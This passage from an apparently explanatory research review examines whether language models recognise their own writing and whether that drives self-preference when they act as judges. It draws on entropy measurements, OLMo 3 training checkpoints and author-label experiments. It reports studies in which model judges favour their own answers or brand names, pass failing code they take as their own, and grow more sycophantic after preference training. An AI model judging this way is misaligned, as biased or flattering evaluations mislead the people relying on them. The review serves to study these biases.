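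The second part happens around layers 14 to 16, where activation at the answer position starts to track whether the model will claim the text as its own. The researchers saw this only in the chat model, and only when the prompt contained the usual markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. In the base model, the direction was also slightly more active on the chat model's text than on human text, but this difference was unrelated to the answer. The base model therefore seems to detect the difference in style without using it to judge authorship.

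Even in the chat model, a text's effect on the answer through this direction was weak. On SAD, for the model's own texts, the strength of activation along the direction had a correlation of about 0.11 with the probability that the model claimed authorship. For human texts, its correlation with the probability that the model denied authorship was about −0.13.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) also confirms that a model's activations can contain far more information about authorship than its answers reveal. Four small models summarised up to 8,192 BBC articles in a sentence or two. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each summary and used these averages to train a simple linear classifier to separate the model's summaries from human ones. Without seeing the article, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 98.6% to 100%, while perplexity alone scored between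 32% and 52%. The classifiers worked about equally well at almost every layer. But they learned from examples labelled by authorship, and the model had no such labels.

In *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), three models of about 8 billion parameters averaged 39% to 49% accuracy when asked whether they had written a single text. Their activations nevertheless separated their own texts from those of people and other models. The researchers used labelled examples to infer the author from the activations, then edited the activations to produce the matching answer. This raised accuracy to between 66% and 88%. Zhou and colleagues describe this as awakening a hidden awareness. A simpler reading is that the activations contain evidence of authorship, and an outside classifier linked that evidence to the answer because the models lacked that link.

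In all these tests, the model reads the text in a fresh prompt. During a conversation, it may have other evidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models can check a reply against their internal activity from before they wrote it. A model judging an old answer can't make this check if it has no record of having produced the answer.

### Does post-training teach recognition?

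Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned to recognise its writing through exposure to its own outputs in post-training. The chat model succeeds where the base model fails, it can still tell its writing from human text when lengths are equal, and it does not rely on perplexity. By elimination, they consider learned knowledge of its own style the most likely explanation.

However, the base model may have failed because nothing had trained it to answer "Yes" or "No" based on a passage's characteristics. In preliminary tests, it claimed nearly every text as its own. The scoring accounts for that habit, but a model whose answers don't depend on the text will still score about 50%. The base model also struggled to identify which of two texts came from an AI, a task that requires no knowledge of its own style. Together with the activity in its early layers, this suggests that post-training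 may have taught the model to report a difference it could already detect.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training the base model to answer authorship questions about other writers, without showing it any assistant text, and then asking it about its own writing. If it succeeded, exposure to its own outputs would not be necessary to recognize them.

Training can teach a model to identify its own writing when that is the explicit goal. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (*Self-Generated Text Recognition*, 2026) tuned three models on labelled examples of their own and others' text. The models generally improved, including on question formats and kinds of text they had not trained on. Ordinary post-training has no such labels, but the model's answers always follow the marker for the assistant's turn. That might be enough for a model to associate a style with the assistant's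 role, which would fit the finding that the middle-layer pattern disappears without the markers.

Another problem is that the chat model may recognise assistant-like text in general rather than its own. The length control suggests this, since the model could still tell its text from human text but mostly not from other assistants' text. The model also needs no special knowledge of itself to tell its text from human text. In the preliminary tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from a different company, could distinguish Llama's text from human text on all four datasets when told that one of the two came from an AI.

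The most direct evidence comes from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), the model gave a probability of about 0.85 that it had written its own one-sentence news summaries and close to zero that it had written the human ones. But it was about as confident that it had written the base model's summaries as its own. G. then had the model write summaries in character, removed the character prompt, and asked whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 for those written as a librarian and 0.05 for those written as a pirate. Since the same model wrote both, it was identifying a style of writing rather than the system that produced it, which G. calls "Assistant-recognition".

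The same experiment shows again that a model doesn't claim to have written a text just because the text is predictable. Famous passages, such as lines from the Declaration of Independence, were highly predictable to the model, but it put almost no probability on having written them. Entropy still seems to play some part, because steering along an internal direction related to it moved the probability that the model claimed authorship from about 0.05 to 0.99. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) finds that models use different mechanisms to report whether they wrote a text and to register this without being asked.

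If a model mostly recognises assistant-like style, that could help explain why it prefers model-written text to human text, but it would not explain well why a model acting as a judge favours its own answers over those of another assistant.

### Why other studies find no recognition

When all the candidate texts come from assistants, recognition often disappears. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), ten models wrote "security questions" meant to draw out answers that would reveal which model was answering. All ten then answered the questions, and each had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that named a model or company.

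No model consistently recognised its own writing. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Weaker models tended to claim stronger models' answers as their own, and the pattern barely changed when the researchers asked which answer the models preferred instead of which they had written. The models seem to have picked the answer they judged best in both cases, so Opus's 88% is not good evidence that it recognised its own answers.

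Some answers also contained obvious clues. Llama 3 70B often began by complimenting the user, and Opus often said that, as an AI system, it could not help, before helping anyway. With answers limited to 100 words, Opus identified its own answers 75% of the time when they contained this kind of refusal, 82% when they had a preamble and 62% when they had neither. The last figure is still above chance, so these openings don't fully explain its accuracy.

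Davidson and colleagues suggest that preference training leads a model to equate "self" with "best". This training repeatedly rewards the model for producing the better of several model-written answers, so an answer that would earn a high reward looks like one the model could have written. If raters at different companies have similar tastes, their models would then agree on which answers to claim as their own, as they did here. The experiment compared only fully trained assistants, so it can't test this explanation. The models may also have been unable to identify their own answers and chosen the ones they judged best instead.

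Newer models did no better in *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. When asked to pick the author of a text from a list of the ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Some models associated these families with high-quality prose in their written reasoning.

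The test also required a model to know its own name, which has nothing to do with style. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" was not a real model. On a simpler yes-or-no question, most models answered "no" nearly every time. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should not claim authorship without being certain. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship.

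A model that always says "no" when asked whether it wrote a text may still put slightly more probability on "yes" for its own text. Ackerman and Panickssery's single-text test can detect this difference, which counting the answers would miss. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in Panickssery and colleagues' news-summary experiment. It was extremely unwilling to claim any summary, but it was the only one of the three models whose probabilities clearly distinguished its own summaries when it saw them one at a time.

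St. Amand and colleagues tested how much a model's ability to recognize its own writing depends on the design of the experiment. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, code and answers to safety questions, showing them either one text or two at a time. Accuracy was generally higher with two texts, and it varied widely by kind of text. Models again tended to identify the better text as their own. In the two-text comparisons, a model's accuracy against a given rival rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which it outscored that rival on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.

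That tendency did not fully explain the models' accuracy. When St. Amand and colleagues used the trend to estimate each model's accuracy against another model with the same Arena score, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 50%, 17 of them clearly. Many newer models may therefore have some ability to recognise their own text among other assistants' text. But an Arena score measures average quality, so one model's summaries could still be better than those of another model with the same score. They also did not control for length, which had accounted for most of Llama 3 8B's apparent ability to tell its own text from other assistants'.

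## At which training stage does a model begin to process its own text differently?

Base models aren't trained to answer questions about authorship, so G. and Lindsey, in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that a model recognizes its own text without asking it who wrote the text. They had the model read a text and recorded the entropy of its next-token prediction at each token. Base models and assistants both make these predictions, so the measurement works at every stage of training.

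### What entropy adds to perplexity

In its own chat turns, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). This is about the entropy when one token has a 99.7% probability and a second token has the rest. On web pages without chat formatting, the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens. Much of this difference is not due to authorship, since web pages also differ from chat answers in subject and format.

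Entropy also differs from perplexity in a way that matters for base models. Let $H$ be the model's entropy just before a token, and let $S = -\log p$ be the surprise of the token that actually follows. Log-perplexity is the average of $S$, which equals the average of $H$ on text the model has freely sampled in the same setting. On another writer's text the two can differ, which gives:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{other}} - \log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{own}} = \big(\bar H_{\text{other}} - \bar H_{\text{own}}\big) + \overline{(S-H)}_{\text{other}}$$

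The left side is the gap that the familiarity account relies on. G. and Lindsey measured only the first term on the right, the entropy gap. The second term is how much more surprising the other writer's tokens are than the model expected. A model could be equally certain on both texts but guess wrong more often on the other writer's. A base model with no entropy gap may therefore still find its own text more familiar.

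### Five assistants read one another's answers

For a tighter comparison, G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and how to make a good cup of coffee. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B. Each model then read all five sets of answers.

Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If each model's lowest score had fallen on a randomly chosen model's answers, the probability of this result would be 1 in 3,125. The pattern can't be explained by one model, such as Llama, writing more predictable answers, because all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. General familiarity with assistant prose can't explain it either, because assistants wrote all the texts.

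The pattern also held when all five models wrote and read as a pirate, and again as a scientist, so the gap isn't limited to the default voice each company gave its assistant. That voice still has some advantage. When Llama read its own text in eight different characters, its entropy was lowest when the reading and writing characters matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant.

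Llama was most certain on its own answers whether they appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without any chat formatting, but the gap in certainty between its own answers and other texts was largest in the assistant's turn. Llama's base model showed no such gap on the same texts.

The gap grew with model size. It was essentially absent in two models of around 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in three models of around 70 billion. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model's uncertainty on other models' text is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many options for each token. The Qwen judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested showed a similar trend, favouring their own losing answers only at 7 billion parameters and above. But many abilities grow with size, so the two trends need not share a cause. The small models read answers by the same five large models,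 which would have hidden part of the small models' gap if large models write more predictably.

### The OLMo 3 checkpoints

Llama's public versions come only from the start and end of post-training. OLMo 3 32B also has public checkpoints from the stages in between, so G. and Lindsey had each checkpoint read its own answers and those of the five chat models.

| Checkpoint | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without chat formatting |
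|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| After instruction tuning | More certain on its own text | Less certain on its own text |
| After DPO | More certain on its own text | More certain on its own text |
| After RLVR | Gap widens | Gap widens the most |

Instruction tuning thus created the gap, but only in text that carried the assistant-role marker. DPO made the gap appear even without the marker, and RLVR widened it.

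Judging prompts normally put both candidate answers in the user's turn, so if the entropy gap causes self-preference, an OLMo 3 judge should show no self-preference after instruction tuning and develop it during DPO. G. and Lindsey did not test this because they never asked a model to rate texts or choose between them.

Each training stage changes the checkpoint's own answers as well as how it processes text. The five chat models had finished their training, and their answers may be more uniform than those of a base model or a newly tuned one. That difference could hide a gap in the OLMo base model, and could also explain why the instruction-tuned checkpoint was less certain on its own text outside the assistant's turn. To separate the two changes, researchers could run each of the four checkpoints on the answers from all four.

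The Llama comparison partly tests whether the gap is absent before post-training. It kept the texts the same and changed only the reader, and the gap appeared only in the chat model. But the base model was reading the chat model's answers rather than its own. The fairest test would compare a base model's text with text by another base model, which neither experiment did.

The stage results also come from a single model family and 20 simple questions. The order of the stages was fixed, so the results can't show whether DPO would create the gap in a model that had skipped instruction tuning.

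### Who wrote OLMo 3's training answers?

A model might read its own text with more certainty because it has trained on that text. We can check this with OLMo 3, because its developers published their data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines built on the same base model: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. G. and Lindsey call their model OLMo-3-32B without naming the line. The name fits Think better, since the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model is OLMo 3.1.

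Other models wrote nearly all the instruction-tuning answers. For Think, the developers collected about 2.25 million examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote most of the new answers for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for chat and safety. For Instruct, the developers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. They also began Instruct training from the instruction-tuned Think model, so the Think data influenced Instruct too.

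The entropy gap therefore appeared before OLMo had trained on its own answers to any meaningful extent. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that Llama 3 8B learned to recognise its writing through exposure to its own outputs. Such exposure does not seem necessary for the implicit signal, though it could still be necessary for a model to say that it wrote something.

Exposure to model-written answers alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce the gap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the last part of the base model's training, and the model still showed no gap. The training may have included too little of this material, or the gap may depend on training only the assistant's side of a conversation, a possibility G. and Lindsey raise.

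If instruction tuning works by making a style familiar, OLMo should also be unusually certain on its teachers' text. This remains untested because the five comparison models did not include QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 or GPT-4.1. Low entropy on QwQ-32B's answers would suggest that the checkpoint had learned its teacher's style, while a clear entropy gap between those answers and OLMo's own would suggest an effect more specific to OLMo.

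The DPO data did not come from human raters. In the Think line, Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better. The Instruct line added 10,000 multi-turn conversations and pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from several models.

When the developers continued instruction tuning a 7-billion-parameter Think checkpoint on Qwen3 32B's answers alone, its average score on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used DPO to favour those answers over the small model's, the score rose to 72.9. The preferred text was the same in both cases, so the difference between DPO and instruction tuning lies partly in the training signal, which in DPO includes the contrast between the two answers in each pair.

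Only the last stage, RLVR, trained OLMo mainly on answers it was writing itself. About a fifth of the Think line's requests were general chat, and a Qwen3 32B judge, rather than a program, scored those answers from 0 to 1, sometimes using a reference answer. The developers also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A wider gap after this stage could reflect training on OLMo's own text, the judge's scoring, or the removal of the penalty.

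None of the three stages is RLHF in the classical sense, so the OLMo results cannot show how RLHF would affect the gap. Researchers could at least isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by testing the RL-Zero models, 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

### How surprise could produce the gap

G. and Lindsey propose that a model tracks how surprising each incoming token is and becomes more or less certain as a result. They first saw a sign of this in base Llama 3.1 70B. When they made its sampling more predictable by lowering the temperature setting, its entropy fell as the text went on. Its entropy stayed about flat at the normal temperature of 1 and rose at a high temperature.

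They then tested single tokens. Starting from a fixed context, they recorded the model's entropy $H$, appended one token with surprise $S$, and measured the new entropy $H'$. They repeated this with likely and unlikely tokens in 20 chat contexts and 50 passages of web text. The results fitted a line:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $a$ is how strongly the model's entropy changes in response to a token that is more or less surprising than expected. The intercept $\beta$ is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, so $H$ is 0.80. The least likely token has a surprise of 2.30, which is 187% above expectation, and the most likely has a surprise of 0.36, which is 56% below. With illustrative values of $a = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, the least likely token would raise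 the entropy by 19% and the most likely would lower it by 6%.

In this example, the rises and falls in entropy average out to zero if the model samples the token itself. Another writer's text usually contains more tokens that the model did not expect, which raises the model's entropy. That would produce an entropy gap between the model's own text and other text even if the model had no representation of authorship.

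But the slope was similar in the base model, the chat model reading web text, and the chat model in a chat. If the slope fully explained the gap, the base model should have shown the gap too, but it did not. One possible reason is that assistants' answers are so regular that they are no more surprising to a base model than its predictions imply.

The three conditions differed in the intercept, which was strongly negative in the chat contexts and close to zero in the other two, so in a chat the model became more certain even after a token of ordinary surprise. G. and Lindsey attribute this to chat formatting, but position could also explain it. Every chat context ended just before the first token of the answer, where many openings are possible, and the second token is often easier to predict once the first is fixed. Measurements in the middle of an answer would show whether the drop in uncertainty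 continues.

To test whether surprise has a causal role, the researchers found internal directions that track it. They grouped the model's activations by the surprise of the latest token, averaged each group, and steered the model toward these averages. Steering toward high surprise raised the model's output entropy, and steering toward low surprise lowered it. Steering along directions that tracked the model's own entropy had almost no effect. Across their range, from 0 to 0.93 nats, output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text.

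The steering test shows that the surprise signal can change entropy, but not that it causes the gap between a model's own text and other text. A direct test would suppress the signal while the model reads both kinds of text and check whether the gap shrinks.

The chat model's activations also differed depending on who wrote the text. In one control, the model read conversations in an identical format, where the assistant's replies were either its own or a small Qwen model's. It represented surprise and entropy along almost unrelated directions in the two cases. G. and Lindsey say they do not know how the model distinguishes them.

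They tentatively explain the training results as a cascade. Post-training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its answers contain more unsurprising tokens. With those tokens in its context, the model becomes more confident still. This would explain why training on other models' answers is enough. At a temperature of 1, however, a model's own tokens are on average exactly as surprising as its predictions imply, so the slope alone can't start the cascade. Starting it requires the negative intercept or sampling at a lower temperature.

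### Explicit detection takes a separate route

G. and Lindsey compared the entropy signal with explicit reports, using prompts that left the topic open, such as a request to think of a food. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct tended to settle on a topic before writing its first word. The researchers then inserted an opening such as "Haggis is" and let the model continue.

The model wrote each opening in reply to a specific request, such as one to describe haggis. When the same opening followed a different request, entropy over the rest of the answer was higher for all eight subjects tested. Entropy therefore depends on whether a text fits what the model was about to say, as well as on who wrote it.

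In the explicit test, the model had to answer a question and then report whether researchers had written the opening of its answer. In five subjects where short insertions reliably triggered detection, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that they had. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. When G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for "think of a food" with those for "describe haggis", the probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

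The reverse change made the model report an insertion in all eight subjects when nothing had been inserted. Both changes worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. The model seems to compare its answer with its stored intention only when it needs to report.

To test whether this comparison uses the surprise signal, the researchers split the effect of the change into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while the remainder reproduced the full effect.

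Wataoka and colleagues found that judges favour text with low perplexity, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity barely predicts which texts Llama 3 8B claims to have written. G. and Lindsey think both findings could be right if the first reflects the implicit signal and the second reflects the explicit one.

The proposal is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. In the experiment, the model compared an opening with a plan it had just made, whereas Llama 3 8B read finished texts in a fresh prompt and had no plan to compare them with. G. and Lindsey also didn't test whether ratings depend on the implicit signal.

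The two kinds of recognition aren't always separate. In G.'s companion study, the same Llama model read summaries it had written as 22 different characters. The higher its entropy was relative to that of the character who wrote a summary, the less likely it was to claim the summary as its own (correlation −0.81). The study's famous passages show that entropy can't fully explain these claims, but the two were closely related among texts the model had written.

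Other studies have found that models' explicit recognition of text does not always match their other responses to it. St. Amand and colleagues found that explicit recognition was generally more accurate when the text appeared in the user's turn than in the assistant's, the opposite of the pattern for the entropy gap. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into the assistant's turn that argued for or against a model's usual preferences. Across eight models, accuracy at detecting the insertion had a correlation of only 0.08 with the tendency to abandon the inserted position. A model may return to its usual preference without detecting the insertion, since it can reject a position without identifying who wrote it.

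### When explicit detection appears

No comparable study tracks explicit recognition of a model's own text across OLMo's checkpoints. The closest is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which tested whether models can detect a change to their activations. The researchers added a direction representing a concept, such as bread, to the activations, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The score was the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, so a model that answers at random scores zero.

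OLMo 3.1 32B scored −11.5 points after instruction tuning and 9.8 after DPO, the first stage at which it distinguished the two cases. To find out why, the researchers trained the instruction-tuned checkpoint further on 5,000 preference pairs. DPO raised its score to 14.4 points, while training it to imitate only the preferred answers left it at −13.5. It scored 0.6 with shuffled pairs and −21.8 with the preferences reversed. Applying DPO directly to the base model gave 8.4 points, so instruction tuning was not required.

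If recognising one's own text works similarly, the implicit signal would start at instruction tuning and the ability to report it would start with preference training. But detecting an altered activation is a different task from recognising a style. Much of the improvement also came from fewer false alarms, which were common until DPO brought them close to zero, so DPO may have taught the model when to answer no.

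Post-training can also suppress reports. In the same study, removing a direction linked to refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised correct detections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in Claude, where versions trained to avoid refusals did better than some older production models. A checkpoint that denies writing a text may therefore have learned to deny such things in general.

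Studies of other traits suggest that the training data matter as much as the stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a bias toward harmless options appeared at DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, but at no stage in OLMo 3 32B Think. The DPO pairs for Instruct compare chat answers, while those for Think contrast strong and weak reasoning.

Different preference pairs have different effects even within one model line. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. Pairs that matched responses from a large Qwen model against those from a small one raised the rate more than pairs judged by GPT did. The entropy gap could also depend on which pairs are used, and running the 20 questions through the checkpoints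 of both OLMo lines would test that directly.

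## Does a model favour a text because it takes the text to be its own?

Evidence that post-training teaches a model to recognise its own writing is mixed. For recognition to explain self-preference, the model must also rate a text higher because it takes the text to be its own.

A model can recognise its own text perfectly and still favour it for some other reason. It might identify whichever text it prefers as its own, as models seemed to do in the security-question experiment by Davidson and colleagues. Familiar phrasing could also make a model both identify a text as its own and rate it highly. To separate these possibilities, an experiment has to change recognition, or apparent authorship, while holding everything else constant.

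### Training models to recognise their own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues changed how well models recognise their own text and checked whether preference changed too. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail. The researchers showed each model its own summary beside one by a person or another model, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which it preferred. Each score is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

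Without extra training, only GPT-4 clearly recognised its own summaries, scoring 0.672 on XSUM and 0.747 on CNN. Its self-preference scores on the same datasets were 0.705 and 0.912. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on recognition, and Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries only from human-written ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the recognition question, using up to 500 articles labelled with the right answers. For comparison, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5.

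| Training of GPT-3.5 | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN recognition | CNN preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, on XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, on CNN | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Length, on CNN | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count, on CNN | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Readability, on CNN | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

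Recognition training raised preference by a similar amount, even on the dataset the model had not trained on. Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence that recognition causes preference, and say that firmer proof would need tools for tracing causes inside a model.

### What else the training could have changed

The length and vowel rows suggest another explanation. Neither task involves authorship, yet on CNN both lowered recognition and preference together. GPT-3.5 may have learned to name the longer summary and kept doing so whatever the question was. This would be easy to do because the prompts share a layout and an instruction to answer only "1" or "2", and differ mainly in the question they contain.

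Training a model to recognise its own summaries could raise its preference score without changing how it judges quality, because the model may keep picking its own summary when asked which one it prefers. The fine-tuning results all come from paired comparisons. A stronger test would train the model on pairs and then have it rate single texts of another kind, where a habit of picking its own summary could not carry over.

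Llama 2's results were less consistent. Panickssery and colleagues report that both models passed 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but Llama 2's listed recognition scores range from 0.454 to 0.793. One control copy, trained on CNN to answer "1" every time, should have scored exactly 0.5 because the order of the summaries alternates. It scored 0.949 on recognition and 0.933 on preference, so the training had an unintended effect.

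Across pairs of summaries, the models also tended to prefer the ones they claimed as their own. Before any fine-tuning, the rank correlation between claiming a summary and preferring it was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for Llama 2 on XSUM. But Llama 2 could barely recognise its own XSUM summaries, so recognition can't explain its correlation. It seems to have used the same cue to decide which summary was its own and which it preferred.

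To test for reverse causation, the researchers checked whether fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries. Judges gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the old ones, so better writing does not explain the higher scores. It is still possible that a model, when asked which summary it wrote, picks the one it prefers.

The same ambiguity affects a later result from Pombal and colleagues, who asked nine open judge models whether they had written each answer. On programming tasks, judges wrongly passed failed answers they identified as their own 1.88 times as often as they passed failed answers from unrelated models. The bias was weaker when they did not recognise their own answers. A judge that misses a bug may also be more likely to identify the code as its own.

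The original scores may also overstate the bias. Roytburg and colleagues used stand-in summaries as a control and found no excess preference in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 on either news dataset, although that control is less reliable for summaries.

### Changing the label and leaving the text alone

Labels allow a cleaner test because they can change who seems to have written a text without changing the text itself. Panickssery and colleagues added the source's name after each summary, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the two names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so its choice mostly followed the label. On CNN, it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. GPT-3.5's preference shifted by 15 points on XSUM and 6 on CNN, and Llama 2's by no more than 1 on either.

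A label naming a text's author also brings in that author's reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had three commercial models judge blog posts under true and false author labels. The name "Claude" raised scores regardless of who wrote the post, and "Gemini" lowered them with every judge, including Gemini. So Claude appeared to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down, although both were following the same ranking of brands.

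A model's reputation can affect the score a judge gives to text labelled with that model's name, even when the judge's own name never appears. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B score answers out of 10. Putting "GPT-2:" in front of an answer lowered its score by 0.38 points on average, while "GPT-4:" made almost no difference.

In the second part of their story experiment, Chae and colleagues did not name any models. Each of the ten judges rated one selection of story ingredients at a time, described either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". For each judge, the researchers matched 40 pairs of selections, each with one by the judge and one by another model. The judge had scored the two selections in a pair about equally when it saw no label. The researchers then showed the judge each selection under both descriptions.

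The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The selection's true source changed it by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. All ten judges scored selections higher when the label said "own" than when it named another model. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under either label, but by more when the label named another model.

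A follow-up used 90 research proposals, which a separate model had first rewritten to even out differences in style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A simple association between "mine" and "good" should have raised feasibility too, so the label must have a more specific effect on at least some questions.

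These results are the best evidence that believed authorship can change a rating. They don't show that judges form such beliefs when nobody tells them who wrote a text. A rough calculation connects the two situations. If a judge puts probability $p_{\text{own}}$ on having written its own text and $p_{\text{other}}$ on having written someone else's, and the label effect scales with that probability, then

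$$\text{unlabelled bias} \approx (p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}}) \times \text{label effect}.$$

A judge with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would overrate its own selections by $0.1 \times 0.43$, or about 0.04 points. Chae and colleagues found a near-zero result without labels, and 0.04 is within its margin of error, so their result is compatible with the recognition account if recognition is weak. It may well be weak, because most models that Bai and colleagues tested denied authorship nearly every time.

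In medicine, by contrast, self-preference fell by about 8% when Ansari and colleagues told judges which model had written each answer. If uncertainty about authorship had been limiting the bias, naming the models should have strengthened it. The judges may have deferred to other models' reputations, or post-training may have made them wary of openly favouring themselves. Either way, most of the bias did not depend on whether the judges knew the names.

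### A preference for an assigned identity

A model can also favour things connected with itself when it has no text of its own to recognise. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and had them write one of two model names after each. On the public website, GPT-4o paired good words with GPT and bad words with Gemini 98.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured their own names.

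The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through its API, where no built-in instructions identified the model. It favoured GPT over Gemini 52.7% of the time, close to chance. Adding one line that identified the model as ChatGPT raised the figure to 94.3%, while a line that identified it as Gemini lowered the figure to 0.2%. The preference even transferred to Kingo, a model the researchers had invented.

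The effect also extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google 97.9% of the time when told it was ChatGPT and 10.0% when told it was Gemini. The effect was weaker for chief executives, and each person's fame seemed to matter more.

Such extreme percentages probably exaggerate the bias, because a model that assigns the first positive word to itself may simply repeat that choice for the rest of the list. The shifts were smaller in practical decisions. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12. Models significantly favoured the option tied to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered security software and medical chatbots.

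Post-training could produce this bias without teaching a model anything about its own style. Developers can train an assistant on conversations in which it states its name and maker and describes itself as helpful and honest. If this training links "me" with "good", the model would favour any text it takes to be its own, whether it relies on a system prompt, a label or a guess.

Lehr and colleagues did not test whether post-training makes models associate themselves with good things. They tested only finished assistants, not base models or training checkpoints, and left the source of the association to future research. Pretraining is a serious alternative, because people tend to do the same and models could learn the habit from their writing. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash linked words like "me" with good words even when no system prompt gave them an identity, which fits either origin. Running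 that version of the task on a base model and each later checkpoint could distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers argue against role-play as an explanation because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results. But that instruction doesn't cancel an instruction to be ChatGPT, so a model could still be answering as it expects ChatGPT to answer.

It is also unclear how much this matters for ordinary judging. Judges often run through an API with no identity cue, and GPT-4o showed no preference for its own name in that setting. They also often compare unlabelled answers, so an assigned identity could affect the verdict only if something in a text led the judge to treat that text as its own.

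### Disguising who wrote an answer

If recognition causes the bias, hiding authorship should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. The models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When the judge's own answer was wrong, identifying it as its own and preferring it were correlated at 0.63.

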